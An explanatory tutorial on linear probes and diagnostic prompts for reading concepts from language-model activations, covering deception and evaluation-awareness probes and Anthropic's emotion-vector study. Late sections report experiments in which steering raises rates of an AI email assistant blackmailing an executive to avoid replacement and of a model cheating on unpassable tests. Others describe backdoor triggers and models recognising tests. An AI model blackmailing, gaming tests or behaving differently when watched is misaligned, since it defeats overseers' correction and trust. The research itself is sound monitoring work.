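# Linear probes and short diagnostic prompts: finding concepts in a language model's activations and checking the result

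## What a linear probe is and what it can show

A linear probe uses a language model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, to predict whether some concept is present. For example, a probe might predict whether a statement is false, or whether a conversation is a test of the model rather than ordinary use. It multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and bases its prediction on the sum. Researchers usually obtain the weights from a small set of short prompts, some with the concept and some without it. The method takes little compute and leaves the model unchanged, but the results are harder to interpret. A probe can separate two sets of prompts perfectly just because one set is longer, ends in question marks, or contains a telltale word, so a high score doesn't by itself show that the model represents the concept.

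### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. Most current models are transformers, stacks of layers in which every layer computes an update to each token's vector. Within a layer, attention moves information from one token position to another, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

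A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It adds to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and every layer takes its input from it and adds its output back. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, write the sum out. Leaving aside some rescaling between layers, the vector after layer ℓ is

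h_ℓ = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ),

where h_0 is the token's starting vector and each bracket holds what one layer contributed. An activation is the value of this vector at one layer and one token position. It contains a few hundred numbers in a small model and can contain tens of thousands in a large one. A prompt of twenty tokens in a model of forty layers yields eight hundred activations, and whoever builds a probe has to decide which of them to read.

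Because layers only add to the stream, information stays in it until a later layer deletes it. An activation from the middle of the stack therefore contains traces of the input's wording and layout, along with intermediate results that later layers may never use. Elhage and colleagues also point out that the stream's individual coordinates have no special status, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust the matrices that read from it and write to it, and the model would behave exactly as before. It is therefore more plausible to look for a concept along a direction that combines many coordinates than in a single coordinate.

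### Concepts as directions

The idea that concepts correspond to directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. In Barez and colleagues' version, the projection of an activation on the direction measures roughly how strongly the concept is present, and adding the direction to the activation changes the model's behaviour accordingly. The hypothesis has a weak form, which covers only some concepts, and a strong form, which covers all of them, so that an activation is approximately a weighted sum of concept directions. The strong form has known counterexamples, but a probe for one concept needs only that concept to be linear. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) uses a space of C − 1 dimensions for a concept with C categories, such as part of speech, so a yes-or-no concept gets a single direction.

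A linear probe for a yes-or-no concept computes

score = w·h + b,

where h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The weights w are the direction. Imagine a model whose activations have only three numbers, and a probe for "this statement is false" with w = (2, −1, 2) and b = −2. Suppose the last token of "Paris is the capital of Italy" produces the activation (1.5, 0.5, 1). The score is

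2 × 1.5 − 1 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 − 2 = 2.5.

If "Rome is the capital of Italy" produces (0.5, 1, 0.5), its score is 1 − 1 + 1 − 2 = −1. With a cut-off at zero, the probe labels the sentence about Paris false and the sentence about Rome true. Logistic regression also converts the score into a probability with the function 1/(1 + e^(−score)), which gives a 0.92 probability that the Paris sentence is false and 0.27 for the Rome sentence. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) uses logistic regression as the baseline in a comparison of deception probes. Researchers can also find a direction without training a classifier, by averaging and subtracting activations. This direction is called a concept vector, and the projection of an activation on it serves as the score.

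In the same toy example, adding (1, 2, 0) to the Paris activation leaves the score unchanged, since 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0. Even in a model with five thousand coordinates, a probe's score is unaffected by any change at right angles to its one direction. The score also doesn't show what caused a change along that direction. If question marks shift activations by (0.5, 0, 0.5), each question gains two points. "Rome is the capital of Italy?" then rises from −1 to 1, on the "false" side of the cut-off, even though it contains no falsehood. A feature like this is a confound if it varies together with the concept in the prompts used to build the probe.

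### Scoring a probe

The usual measure of a probe's success is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose a probe for false statements gives three false statements scores of 2.5, 1.2 and 0.3, and three true ones scores of 0.8, −0.4 and −1. The false statement scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs of one false and one true statement, and the exception is the pair with scores 0.3 and 0.8. The AUROC is therefore 8/9, or about 0.89. Random scoring would give about 0.5, and a value near zero means that the probe ranks almost every pair backwards.

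AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so b and the choice of cut-off don't affect it. Using the probe as an alarm does require a cut-off, and a probe with a high AUROC can still miss many cases when the cut-off is set to keep false alarms rare. In the example, a cut-off that avoids all false alarms must be at or above 0.8, and it misses one false statement in three. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in AI agents under pressure, a probe for falsification reached an AUROC of 0.979 on recorded agent runs. With the cut-off set to allow false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification. At 1%, it caught 18.9%.

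### From image classifiers to deception monitors

The term "probe" in this sense comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), a paper on image recognition. Alain and Bengio trained a separate linear classifier on each layer's activations to predict the picture's category, without letting the classifiers influence the network. They compared these probes to thermometers placed at many points. In ResNet-50, a widely used image network, the probes' error fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 after the last block, with almost no increases along the way.

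Each layer computes its output from the layer before it, so no layer can hold more information about the picture than its predecessor. The raw pixels already determine whether there is a lion in the grass, but the answer becomes easier to read with a linear function in deeper layers, and a probe measures how easy it is. Alain and Bengio also ran probes on a small network for handwritten digits before training, when its weights were still random. The error dropped from 8% to 2% through the random layers alone, so a property can become easy to read in a network that has learned nothing about it.

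Language researchers had begun similar work a year earlier. In the critical review *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) traces it to two 2015 papers that trained classifiers to predict grammatical and semantic properties from word embeddings, which are fixed vectors for single words. Others soon did the same with translation systems and sentence encoders. Belinkov stresses that a probe's accuracy depends on the probe and its dataset as much as on the model under study, and that early work largely assumed that a model uses the information a probe finds.

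Researchers have since moved from probing for parts of speech to probing for things a model's own text may not reliably reveal, such as whether it is telling the truth, is deceiving someone or has recognised a test. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compared eight earlier linear probes for truth, lies and deception, which differed mainly in the data used to build them. Results vary widely with the setting. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 for linear probes on strategic deception outside their training data, but near 0.37, worse than chance, in other settings. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts and reached 98.7% on a test in which agents pursue hidden side tasks, compared with 97.7% for the best monitor that read the agents' actions as text. They also introduced a nonlinear probe, a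 small transformer that combines many layers and tokens.

### Prompts that produce a direction and prompts that test it

An eliciting prompt is one whose activations are used to compute a direction. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used sixteen pairs of eliciting prompts. One prompt in each pair contained a line such as "You are talking to a real user:" and the other "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". For each pair, they subtracted one prompt's last-token activations from the other's. They then averaged the sixteen differences and scaled the result to length one.

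They tested the direction on 100 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, and 100 from MASK, a benchmark of honesty, using ten fresh draws. None of this material had been used to compute the direction. In each of six models the AUROC exceeded 0.7 at the best layer, though it fell below 0.5 at several layers. Since the direction carries over from sixteen one-line announcements to unrelated datasets, it captures something more general than the announcements. But benchmark items and casual chats differ in purpose, topic, length and layout, and the AUROC does not show which of these differences the direction follows.

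A diagnostic prompt is a short prompt, separate from the eliciting prompts, that tests what a direction responds to. For awareness of being tested, one could write a message from a pupil who pastes in a homework problem and asks for help. The message looks like a benchmark item but isn't one. If it scores as high for "evaluation" as real benchmark items do, the direction probably responds to the exam format. A probe suite is a set of concepts, each with its eliciting prompts, direction and diagnostic prompts.

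Short questions can also provide a place to read the model's activations. Hollinsworth and colleagues append a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" to a transcript, fill in the answer themselves, and read the activations there. They do this once with "Yes." and once with "No.", then subtract one probe score from the other to cancel whatever the surrounding conversation adds to both.

### Decodable, represented, used

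A high probe score can be evidence for three increasingly strong claims: that the concept can be decoded from the model's activations, that the model represents the concept itself rather than something correlated with it, and that the model causally uses the concept.

Calling a concept decodable means only that a probe can predict it from the activations. Testing this requires examples held back from the fitting and a baseline score for comparison, because random directions and untrained networks can do surprisingly well. One such baseline, the control task, repeats the whole procedure with meaningless labels. Belinkov reports that flexible, nonlinear probes often do well on control tasks by memorising the labels, while linear probes tend to show a larger gap between their scores on real and meaningless labels.

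To show that a model represents the concept itself, a researcher has to rule out that the probe is detecting something correlated with it. This requires prompts matched in format and vocabulary, rewordings, new material, and prompts that require the concept without naming it. In a 2024 experiment that Barez and colleagues recount, MacDiarmid and colleagues studied a model with a hidden harmful behaviour that a trigger in the input set off. They computed a direction from prompts that asked whether the model was doing something dangerous, with the answer "yes" in some and "no" in others. None of these prompts contained the trigger or the behaviour, but the direction still identified triggered inputs with an AUROC above 99%. Their explanation was that the trigger changed the activations so much that many directions would have separated triggered from untriggered inputs. The direction therefore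 works well as an alarm but is weak evidence that the model represents its own dangerousness. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, found a related weakness in probes for test awareness. When the task text was held constant, the choice of prompt announcing an evaluation determined the reported score and whether it rose or fell with model size.

Showing that a model causally uses a concept requires intervening on the model while it runs. Steering adds a multiple of the concept's direction to the activations. Ablation removes the activations' component along that direction. Interchange replaces that component with the value it takes on another input. If the model uses the concept, its output should change in the way we would expect from changing that concept.

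A probe's accuracy does not guarantee that changing the activations it reads will change the model's behavior. In a study described in Belinkov's review, Ravichander and colleagues trained models on data in which a linguistic property did not help with the task, yet probes could still predict the property from the activations. The review also describes two intervention studies with different results. Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe's signal to adjust activations and improved a model's handling of subject-verb agreement, while Elazar and colleagues removed properties that probes had predicted with high accuracy and found that performance did not necessarily suffer much. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared a family of candidate directions for each concept and found that, in every model tested, the best direction for reading the concept was not the best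 one for steering it.

Even a successful intervention may not show what the model does without it. When Heidari and colleagues steered models towards the "evaluation" side of their direction, the models spoke more often of being tested, which raised the ratings of their answers by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Without steering, a prompt's probe score barely predicted whether the model would mention a test, with correlations below 0.19 in every model and at every layer. At full strength, the added vector was as long as an average activation, and a change that large can affect the output through a mechanism that the model seldom uses on ordinary prompts.

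## Writing the prompts that bring out a concept

Subtracting one set of activations from another removes what the prompts have in common and keeps every difference between them, so the prompts limit what the resulting direction can mean. If every prompt about fear mentions a pounding heart and no other prompt does, the direction represents both fear and pounding hearts, and no arithmetic on those prompts' activations can separate the two. Researchers mostly use one of four designs. They change one word in a fixed template, write pairs of prompts that differ in a statement or an instruction, have a model write texts that express the concept, or collect existing labeled texts.

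### One template with a changing word

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether the Claude models of the AI company Anthropic can notice and name a concept that a researcher adds to their activations. The test needed fifty concept vectors of the same kind. Lindsey's eliciting prompt was the user message "Tell me about {word}." followed by the label "Assistant:", after which the model would begin its reply. He recorded the activation at the colon of that label for words such as "poetry", "dust" and "secrecy". From each he subtracted the mean activation at the same position for 100 other words, among them "gondolas", "laughter" and "justice":

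v_word = h_word − (1/100) × (sum of h over the baseline words).

The subtraction removes the chat format and the request for an explanation, since all the prompts share them. The recipe takes minutes and uses the same steps for every concept, and Lindsey reports that it worked across the models he tried. Adding enough of the vector makes a model's answers drift towards the word.

The peculiarities of the baseline words average out, but the word of interest supplies only one activation, so its spelling, its frequency and whether it is plural stay in the vector along with its meaning. Lindsey also points out that the reversed vector has no obvious meaning, because the recipe compares a word with many unrelated words and never with an opposite. A more basic problem is that the template turns every concept into a topic. "Tell me about secrecy" brings out secrecy as something to explain, which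 may have little in common with keeping a secret. For a concept such as "this is a test" or "this statement is false", an essay about testing or lying could easily score higher on such a vector than an actual test or lie.

*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) uses the template "Here is a word: c", with each word in place of c. It averages the activations over the word's own tokens, subtracts the same average for 99 baseline words and scales the result to length one. The two recipes capture different information. Attention in these models carries information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activations at the word's own tokens reflect only the word and the four words before it. The colon after "Assistant" comes after the whole request, and the model computes the first word of its reply there. A vector read at the colon can therefore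 contain the plan to talk about poetry as well as the concept of poetry.

### Contrast pairs

A contrast pair uses one matched prompt as the baseline instead of many baseline words. Heidari and colleagues vary a statement about the situation, telling the model that it is dealing with either a real user or an AI evaluator. Other pairs vary an instruction, for example by asking the same question with "answer truthfully" or "answer with a lie". Researchers usually read the activations at the last token, because the model has processed the whole prompt by then and both versions can end in identical text.

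Pairs of prompts can capture concepts that no single word names, and they give both ends of the direction a meaning. Because the topic stays fixed within each pair, sixteen pairs can be enough. But the direction may also reflect the words that distinguish the prompts. For example, "evaluator" is longer and rarer than "user", and a direction from these pairs may respond to talk of evaluators in general. When the prompts are instructions, the model may also fail to follow them, in which case the label describes what the model was asked to do rather than what it did.

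Even a simple pair of prompts can differ in unintended ways. Lindsey built an "all caps" vector by subtracting the activations for a control prompt from those for a prompt in capital letters. Such a pair also tends to differ in length, because capitals usually break into more tokens than lower-case text. When he added the vector to the activations of Claude Opus 4.1, the model described the added concept as related to loudness or shouting, so the vector apparently represented what capitals suggest as well as how they look. Lindsey used pairs only for a few hand-picked examples. He found it hard to produce many prompts that invoke a concept indirectly in a controlled way, because the same prompt may lead different models to represent different concepts at different tokens.

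### Model-written stories and labelled natural text

A model can write the eliciting texts itself, and can produce more of them than any researcher would write by hand. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) did this in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* to study emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model. They gave the model a topic and asked for stories that "follow a character who is feeling {emotion}". The stories could not use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, and had to convey the emotion through actions, bodily sensations, dialogue, thoughts and circumstances. They then fed the stories back through the model and averaged the activations over many tokens, because the emotion is spread through each story.

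The ban keeps the label out of the text, and averaging over a thousand varied stories reduces the influence of any one story's incidental details. But the stories share the habits of the model that wrote them. In four of the paper's sixty sample stories, a character wipes their hands on a pair of jeans. Two of these are under "nervous", one under "desperate" and one under "guilty". A direction computed from such stories can easily include the model's stock gestures for an emotion.

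Natural data avoids a prompt writer's habits. The early probes for parts of speech used ordinary sentences in which linguists had marked each word as a noun, a verb and so on, and read the activation at each marked word. When a label covers a whole document, researchers read the activation at the last token or average the activations over all tokens. Natural text resembles the text a probe will be used on, but it isn't balanced across the classes being compared. Heidari and colleagues used WildChat and MASK only to test their direction. If they had computed it from those datasets, it would have included the differences in topic and layout between casual chats and benchmark items.

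Natural text also has artefacts. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of conversations with chatbots, placeholders such as "NAME_1" stand in for people's names. A probe for joy trained on many passages like "NAME_1 was overjoyed" could learn to respond to the placeholder.

The choice of tokens at which activations are read can change the result as much as the choice of texts. Sofroniew and colleagues had a model write dialogues in which a human and an AI assistant each feel a specified emotion. From these dialogues they computed two vectors for each emotion, one for when the person or AI speaking at the tokens being read feels it, and one for when the other party does. The two vectors were nearly at right angles. Replacing "Human" and "Assistant" with neutral names hardly changed them.

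### From 205,200 stories to 171 vectors

The emotion study by Sofroniew and colleagues includes a complete probe suite and an intervention. The researchers began with 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless", and 100 topics such as "A neighbor wants to install a fence". Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote twelve stories, each about a paragraph long, for every combination of topic and emotion, or 1,200 stories per emotion and 205,200 in all. The researchers read ten stories for each of thirty emotions to check that the emotion was present.

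They recorded the activations at every layer and averaged them over each story from the 50th token onward, by which point a reader should be able to tell what the character feels. Averaging again over an emotion's 1,200 stories gives a mean activation m_e. The emotion vector is that mean minus the average of all 171 means:

v_e = m_e − (m_1 + m_2 + … + m_171)/171.

Every topic appears equally often with every emotion, so topic details such as the fence and the neighbour cancel out. Anything all the stories share, such as a character with strong feelings, also cancels out. The vector for "afraid" therefore represents what distinguishes fear from the other emotions on the list, and it may not separate emotional from unemotional text.

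The researchers noticed that scores on the raw vectors sometimes changed for reasons unrelated to emotion. To correct this, they had the model write dialogues on the same topics in which a person asks an AI for help with code, facts or practical tasks. The prompt ruled out any feeling, and even pleasantries such as "Great question!". They computed the principal components of the activations on these dialogues, which are the directions along which the activations vary most. They then removed the top components, which together accounted for half the variance, from each emotion vector, because whatever varies strongly in unemotional text is unlikely to be emotion. This reduced fluctuations from token to token, but the main findings were the same without it. It also can't remove confounds that are absent from the neutral dialogues, such as mentions of sweaty palms. Most of the later tests use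 one layer about two thirds of the way through the model.

### Diagnostic prompts for the emotion vectors

Sofroniew and colleagues first checked the vectors without writing prompts for the purpose. They used the vectors to score a large collection of documents and conversations, and found that the highest-scoring passages illustrated the right emotions. They also multiplied each vector by the matrix that turns the model's last activation into scores for the next token. The "desperate" vector gave high scores to "desperate", "urgent" and "bankrupt", and the "sad" vector to "grief", "tears" and "lonely". Since the stories avoided the emotion words, this link must come from what the model associates with the stories.

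The researchers next used twelve short user messages, each meant to evoke one emotion without naming it. In the "afraid" message, a user whose phone is about to die reports that someone is trying to break into the apartment and asks what to do. The researchers read the activation at the colon after "Assistant" and compared its direction with twelve of the emotion vectors. The vector for the intended emotion generally stood out. The "loving" vector scored high on all twelve messages, which the researchers connect to the assistant's tendency to reply with sympathy.

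Measuring at the colon is a deliberate choice that affects what the score means. In a separate set of eight prompts, the user's mood differed from the expected mood of the reply. Scores at the colon correlated at 0.87 with scores on the reply the model then wrote, while scores at the end of the user's message correlated at 0.59. An emotion vector's score at the colon therefore mostly reflects the tone of the coming reply.

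Twelve messages, one per emotion, make a small test. The messages leave out the emotion's name but still contain emotional language. The one for "angry" ends with "I want to scream", and the one for "guilty" ends with "I feel terrible". A probe that had only learned which words often appear with anger or guilt could pass the test.

The researchers therefore wrote templates in which only a number changes. One reads "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain". Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that the "afraid" score rises and the "calm" score falls as the dose approaches life-threatening levels. In a second template, the user has taken either 1000 or 8000 mg, feels great, has no pain left and asks for more. At the digit, the early layers show no systematic difference between the two versions. In the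 late layers, the "terrified" score is higher for 8000 mg, especially at the colon.

The versions of each template share their topic, format, length and emotional vocabulary, so none of these can explain the change in score. The model must have combined the number with the drug. In the cheerful version, the "terrified" score rises even though the user reports feeling wonderful, so the vector doesn't represent the mood the user expresses.

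The score may be tracking something other than fear. In the Tylenol templates, a more dangerous dose is also a larger number, so the score may only be following the number's size. Separating the two requires a template in which a larger number is good news, such as the number of months someone's savings will last. The score may also follow a related concept, such as danger or medical emergency, because an overdose raises all of them together. And since the score is read at the colon, it may reflect the model preparing to write an urgent warning. A prompt that describes danger but calls for a calm reply would help to tell these explanations apart.

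Two more templates test whether the scores depend only on nearby words. In one, a message says that the user is not feeling some emotion. At the emotion word, that emotion still scores high in early layers but near zero in late layers. In the other, a couple's life has been "really hard" or "really good" lately, and the same sentence about their anniversary party follows. Late layers score that sentence differently in the two cases. Both results are evidence that the scores reflect more than individual words, at least in the late layers.

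### Preferences and steering

To find out whether the model uses the emotion vectors, Sofroniew and colleagues measured its preferences among 64 activities they wrote, ranging from "be trusted with something important to someone" to "help someone defraud elderly people of their savings". They asked the model to choose between two activities in all 4,032 ordered pairs, and counted the answer it scored higher, "A" or "B", as its choice. They then used the choices to compute an Elo rating, as in chess, for each activity. Being trusted was rated 2465, formatting data into tables 1374, and helping to defraud the elderly 583.

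They then asked "How would you feel about {activity}?" separately for each activity and measured the emotion scores on the tokens that describe the activity. Across the 64 activities, the "blissful" score correlated with the Elo rating at 0.71 and the "hostile" score at −0.74.

Much of this correlation comes from the contrast between harmful and harmless activities. Sixteen of the 64 activities are categorised as "misaligned" or "unsafe", and fourteen of those have a negative "blissful" score, compared with five of the other 48. Among those 48, the published scores and ratings correlate at only about 0.50. The top-ranked activity, openly admitting uncertainty, has a "blissful" score close to zero, while working on something boring has a high score but a low rank.

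Preference and emotion score could also be correlated because both depend on a third factor, such as harmfulness. So the researchers split the activities into two halves and steered one half. Whenever a steered activity appeared in a choice, they added an emotion vector half as long as an average activation to the middle-layer activations at that activity's tokens. The "blissful" vector raised the steered activities by 212 Elo points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had been evenly matched with another would now win about 77% of the time with the "blissful" vector and 15% with the "hostile" vector.

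They repeated this with 35 vectors. The more strongly an emotion's score had correlated with preference before steering, the more steering with its vector changed preference (correlation 0.85). This is the study's best evidence that the vectors influence the model's preferences as well as being readable from its activations, because the sizes of the effects correlate with measurements made without any intervention. Steering that merely confused the model wouldn't produce this pattern.

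However, the 35 vectors are not independent tests. How well an emotion's score predicts preference correlates at 0.76 with how pleasant a language model rated the emotion. A single direction from unpleasant to pleasant, shared by all the vectors, could therefore produce most of the 0.85. The experiment is much stronger evidence that pleasantness affects preference than that bliss, pride and gratitude each have a separate effect.

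Steering strength is another concern. The researchers steered the model with "blissful" and asked it to describe defrauding the elderly. At strength 0.3, it called the fraud "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At 0.5, the strength used in the preference experiment, it left out the fraud and wrote about brightening someone's day. Part of the change in preference may therefore occur because the model no longer registers which activity it is choosing.

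The results by layer are another reason to distinguish between information that can be read from the activations and information the model uses. Emotion scores correlated with preferences about equally in all layers, but steering had a strong effect only in the middle ones.

The researchers also steered the model in tests of misconduct, using vectors no more than a tenth as long as an average activation. In one test, an AI email assistant learns that it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. In another, the model has to write code for tests that can't be passed without cheating. Steering towards "desperate" or away from "calm" made blackmail and cheating much more frequent, and steering the other way made them rarer. Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so pleasantness alone doesn't explain these effects. Steering towards "loving",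 "happy" or "calm" made the model more inclined to flatter users, and steering away from them made it harsher. The researchers used an earlier version of the model for the blackmail test, because the released version recognises the scenario as a test so often that it doesn't blackmail anyone.

A simpler experiment tested whether the vectors carry the plots of the stories. When researchers steered the model with an emotion vector and asked it "What just happened?", it still answered that the conversation had only begun. Its tone sometimes changed, but it didn't invent plot events such as a lost ring or an eviction notice.

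### Confounds in the stories, and replications on open models

Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that the vectors are "likely still afflicted by some dataset confounds". They also report that, within the stories, the scores are highest where a character's emotion shows and lower in the surrounding narration. This is evidence against a confound that affects a whole story, such as its style, but not against confounds such as gestures and bodily sensations, which occur in the same passages as the emotion.

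A dataset can make a failed probe look successful, as the researchers found when they tried to build one for a character's underlying emotion, including when the character hides it or talks about something else. They generated dialogues under five such conditions and trained a logistic regression on fifteen emotions. On dialogues held back from training, its accuracy ranged from 39% to 83% across the conditions, compared with 7% for guessing. On natural documents its scores were very low, and the top passages contained little recognisable emotion. The researchers concluded that it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues. The held-back dialogues came from the same prompts and had the same quirks, so they could not expose the problem.

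*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) repeated the extraction on a version of Google's Gemma 2 27B that had not been trained as an assistant. Anthropic had not released its stories, so Hollowell had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 205,200 new ones from the same prompt. Of the 300 he checked by hand, 298 clearly showed the intended emotion, and none used the forbidden word.

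The comparison is of how the 171 vectors are positioned relative to one another. In Claude, they differ most along an axis from fear to joy. For the 45 emotions that people have rated for pleasantness, position on this axis correlates with the ratings at 0.81. In Gemma the correlation was 0.72. A second axis, from calm to agitated emotions, correlated with human ratings at 0.66 in Claude and 0.67 in Gemma. But Hollowell doesn't count the second axis as replicated, because in Gemma it appeared only in the later layers and only with the full list of emotions. With random subsets of 27 emotions, the typical correlation fell to 0.43.

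He then ran the same procedure on Gemma's token embeddings, the starting vectors that enter the first layer. The pleasantness axis still correlated with human ratings at 0.48, and "afraid" and "scared" were already almost parallel. A good part of the arrangement therefore comes from which words the stories contain. Sofroniew and colleagues had expected this and treated the arrangement only as a sanity check. The agitation axis correlated at only 0.18 in the embeddings, so Gemma's layers must produce most of its match with human ratings.

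Hollowell looked up the token in natural text on which each vector scored highest. For just over half of the 171 vectors, it was a number, a punctuation mark, a blank or a function word such as "the". Random directions scored highest on such tokens more often, about 66% of the time. For 36 vectors, the top token was the digit in a placeholder like "NAME_1". The passages around these top tokens mostly suited the vector's emotion, so the vectors find emotional passages but don't show where in the passage the emotion is.

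Sixteen vectors for varieties of fear shared most of their top passages, and Hollowell compares them to a single detector of racing hearts. The overlap may well come from the story prompt, which called for physical sensations instead of the emotion's name.

When Hollowell tried the twelve scenarios on Gemma, the intended emotion did not score highest in any of them, because each vector had its own baseline and some scored high on everything. He took the readings at the end of the user's message, a position that had also predicted the reply less well in Claude. After he subtracted each vector's average score, the intended emotion was among the top fifteen in all twelve. He chose that correction only after the planned test failed, so he treats the result as a lead to follow up. He did not run steering experiments to test whether Gemma uses these directions.

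A second replication, *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026), varied the stories. It extracted emotion vectors from two smaller open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, using one set of stories written by each model. The pleasantness axis reached correlations of up to 0.76 and 0.83 with human ratings. Hollowell reports that the agitation axis's best correlations were between 0.17 and 0.21 with one set of stories and between 0.41 and 0.45 with the other. Hollowell also cites work by Maheswaran and Desarkar in which emotion vectors from different datasets could replace one another with little loss. The pleasantness axis has now appeared in four models and with several sets of stories, while the strength of the agitation axis depends partly on which model wrote the stories.

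## Computing the direction from the activations

The prompts produce a set of activations, each labeled by whether the concept is present, and a formula computes a direction from this set. Researchers use several formulas, which can give very different directions for the same activations. Some of these directions predict the label almost perfectly, but changing the activations along them barely affects the model's output.

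### Five formulas

The difference of means needs only two averages. If m₁ is the mean activation of the examples with the concept and m₀ is the mean of those without it, then

w = m₁ − m₀.

The difference between the two means gives the direction along which they are furthest apart. Heidari and colleagues averaged the differences over sixteen contrast pairs, which gives the same result because an average of differences equals a difference of averages. The formula does not account for how widely the examples scatter around their means.

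Logistic regression finds the weights that make the correct labels most probable. With y_i = 1 for examples that have the concept, y_i = 0 for the others, and p_i = 1/(1 + e^(−(w·h_i + b))), it minimises

−Σ [y_i log p_i + (1 − y_i) log(1 − p_i)].

Examples near the boundary between the classes influence the result most, because those far on the correct side already have a probability close to 1 for their own label. If some direction separates the examples perfectly, scaling up its weights always lowers the sum, so the sum has no minimum. This is normal with few prompts, since sixteen pairs give only 32 activations, each with thousands of coordinates. Researchers therefore add a penalty on large weights, usually λ‖w‖², a constant λ times the sum of the squared weights. As λ shrinks towards zero, the direction approaches the one that leaves the widest gap between the two classes.

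Least squares treats the label as a number to predict, so it also works for targets such as a year. With f_i as the target for example i, it minimises

Σ (w·h_i + b − f_i)²,

and the solution is w = C⁻¹c. The matrix C contains the variances and covariances of the activations' coordinates, and the list c contains each coordinate's covariance with the target. For a yes-or-no label, c is proportional to m₁ − m₀, so least squares amounts to the difference of means with a correction for how the coordinates vary together. With fewer examples than coordinates, C has no inverse and infinitely many choices of w fit the data equally well.

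Ridge regression adds the penalty λ‖w‖² to the least-squares sum, which makes the solution unique:

w = (C + (λ/n)I)⁻¹c,

where n is the number of examples and I is the identity matrix. Setting λ to zero gives least squares. As λ grows, the direction turns towards c, which for a yes-or-no label is the difference of means.

The first principal component of paired differences requires contrast pairs. For each pair, one subtracts the activation without the concept from the activation with it, d_i = h_i⁺ − h_i⁻, and takes the direction of length one that maximises

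Σ (w·d_i)².

Principal component analysis finds the axis along which the differences between paired activations are largest, whatever causes them. The axis has no sign, so labels are needed to determine which end represents the concept. Standard software first subtracts the mean of the data. If every difference is computed as "with" minus "without", that mean is the difference of means, so the software removes it. Randomising the order of subtraction avoids this problem. Other methods need no labels. Contrast-consistent search, for example, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

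With enough examples, all five formulas give the same direction if the activations scatter equally in every direction around their class means. Real activations don't, so the directions can differ, by an amount that depends on the concept and the model. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares logistic regression with the difference of means, layer by layer, in a Llama and a Qwen model. For compassion, the two directions were almost parallel, with mean cosines of 0.99 and 0.98. For honesty, the mean cosine was 0.94 in Llama but only 0.80 in Qwen, an angle of about 37 degrees. The honest and dishonest examples overlapped more in Qwen, so logistic regression could gain accuracy by using a direction at an angle to the line between the means.

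### Half the weight on an empty channel

An example with two coordinates, or channels, shows why a good classifier may point away from the concept. Channel 1 contains a signal plus noise, and channel 2 contains only the same noise. The signal is +1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent. The noise is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 2.

If the concept is present and the noise is 3, the activation is (4, 3). If the concept is absent and the noise is 2, the activation is (1, 2). Channel 1 is positive in both cases, but channel 1 minus channel 2 is 1 in the first and −1 in the second. The subtraction recovers the signal exactly, so the weights (1, −1) classify every example correctly. Channel 2's weight is as large as channel 1's, even though channel 2 carries no information about the concept by itself.

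The class means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the difference of means points along channel 1. With a cut-off at zero, it labels an example correctly unless the noise exceeds the signal in the opposite direction, which gives an accuracy of about 69%. Least squares finds the perfect classifier: the variances are 5 and 4, the covariance between the channels is 4, and solving for w gives exactly (1, −1). The other formulas fall elsewhere:

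| Method | Weights on channels 1 and 2 | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 1, −1 | 100% |
| Ridge regression with λ/n = 4 | 2, −1 | 84% |
| Difference of means | 1, 0 | 69% |
| First component of paired differences, separate noise in each prompt | 0.79, 0.62 | 61% |

The principal component does worst because the two prompts of a pair differ more in noise than in signal, so the axis of largest difference lies close to the noise. If both prompts in every pair had the same noise, subtraction would cancel it and the component would point exactly along channel 1. Well-matched pairs therefore matter more for this method than for the others.

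The two-channel case comes from brain imaging. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) use it in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* to warn against reading a decoder's weights as a map of where the brain processes something. In their version, the shared noise could be a heartbeat that two sensors pick up. They imagine a surgeon who uses such weights to decide where to cut and removes the wrong tissue. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) repeats the example and calls the noise in channel 2 a suppressor. In another of Haufe and colleagues' examples, the classes differ only in channel 1, but the best classifier puts twice as much weight on channel 2.

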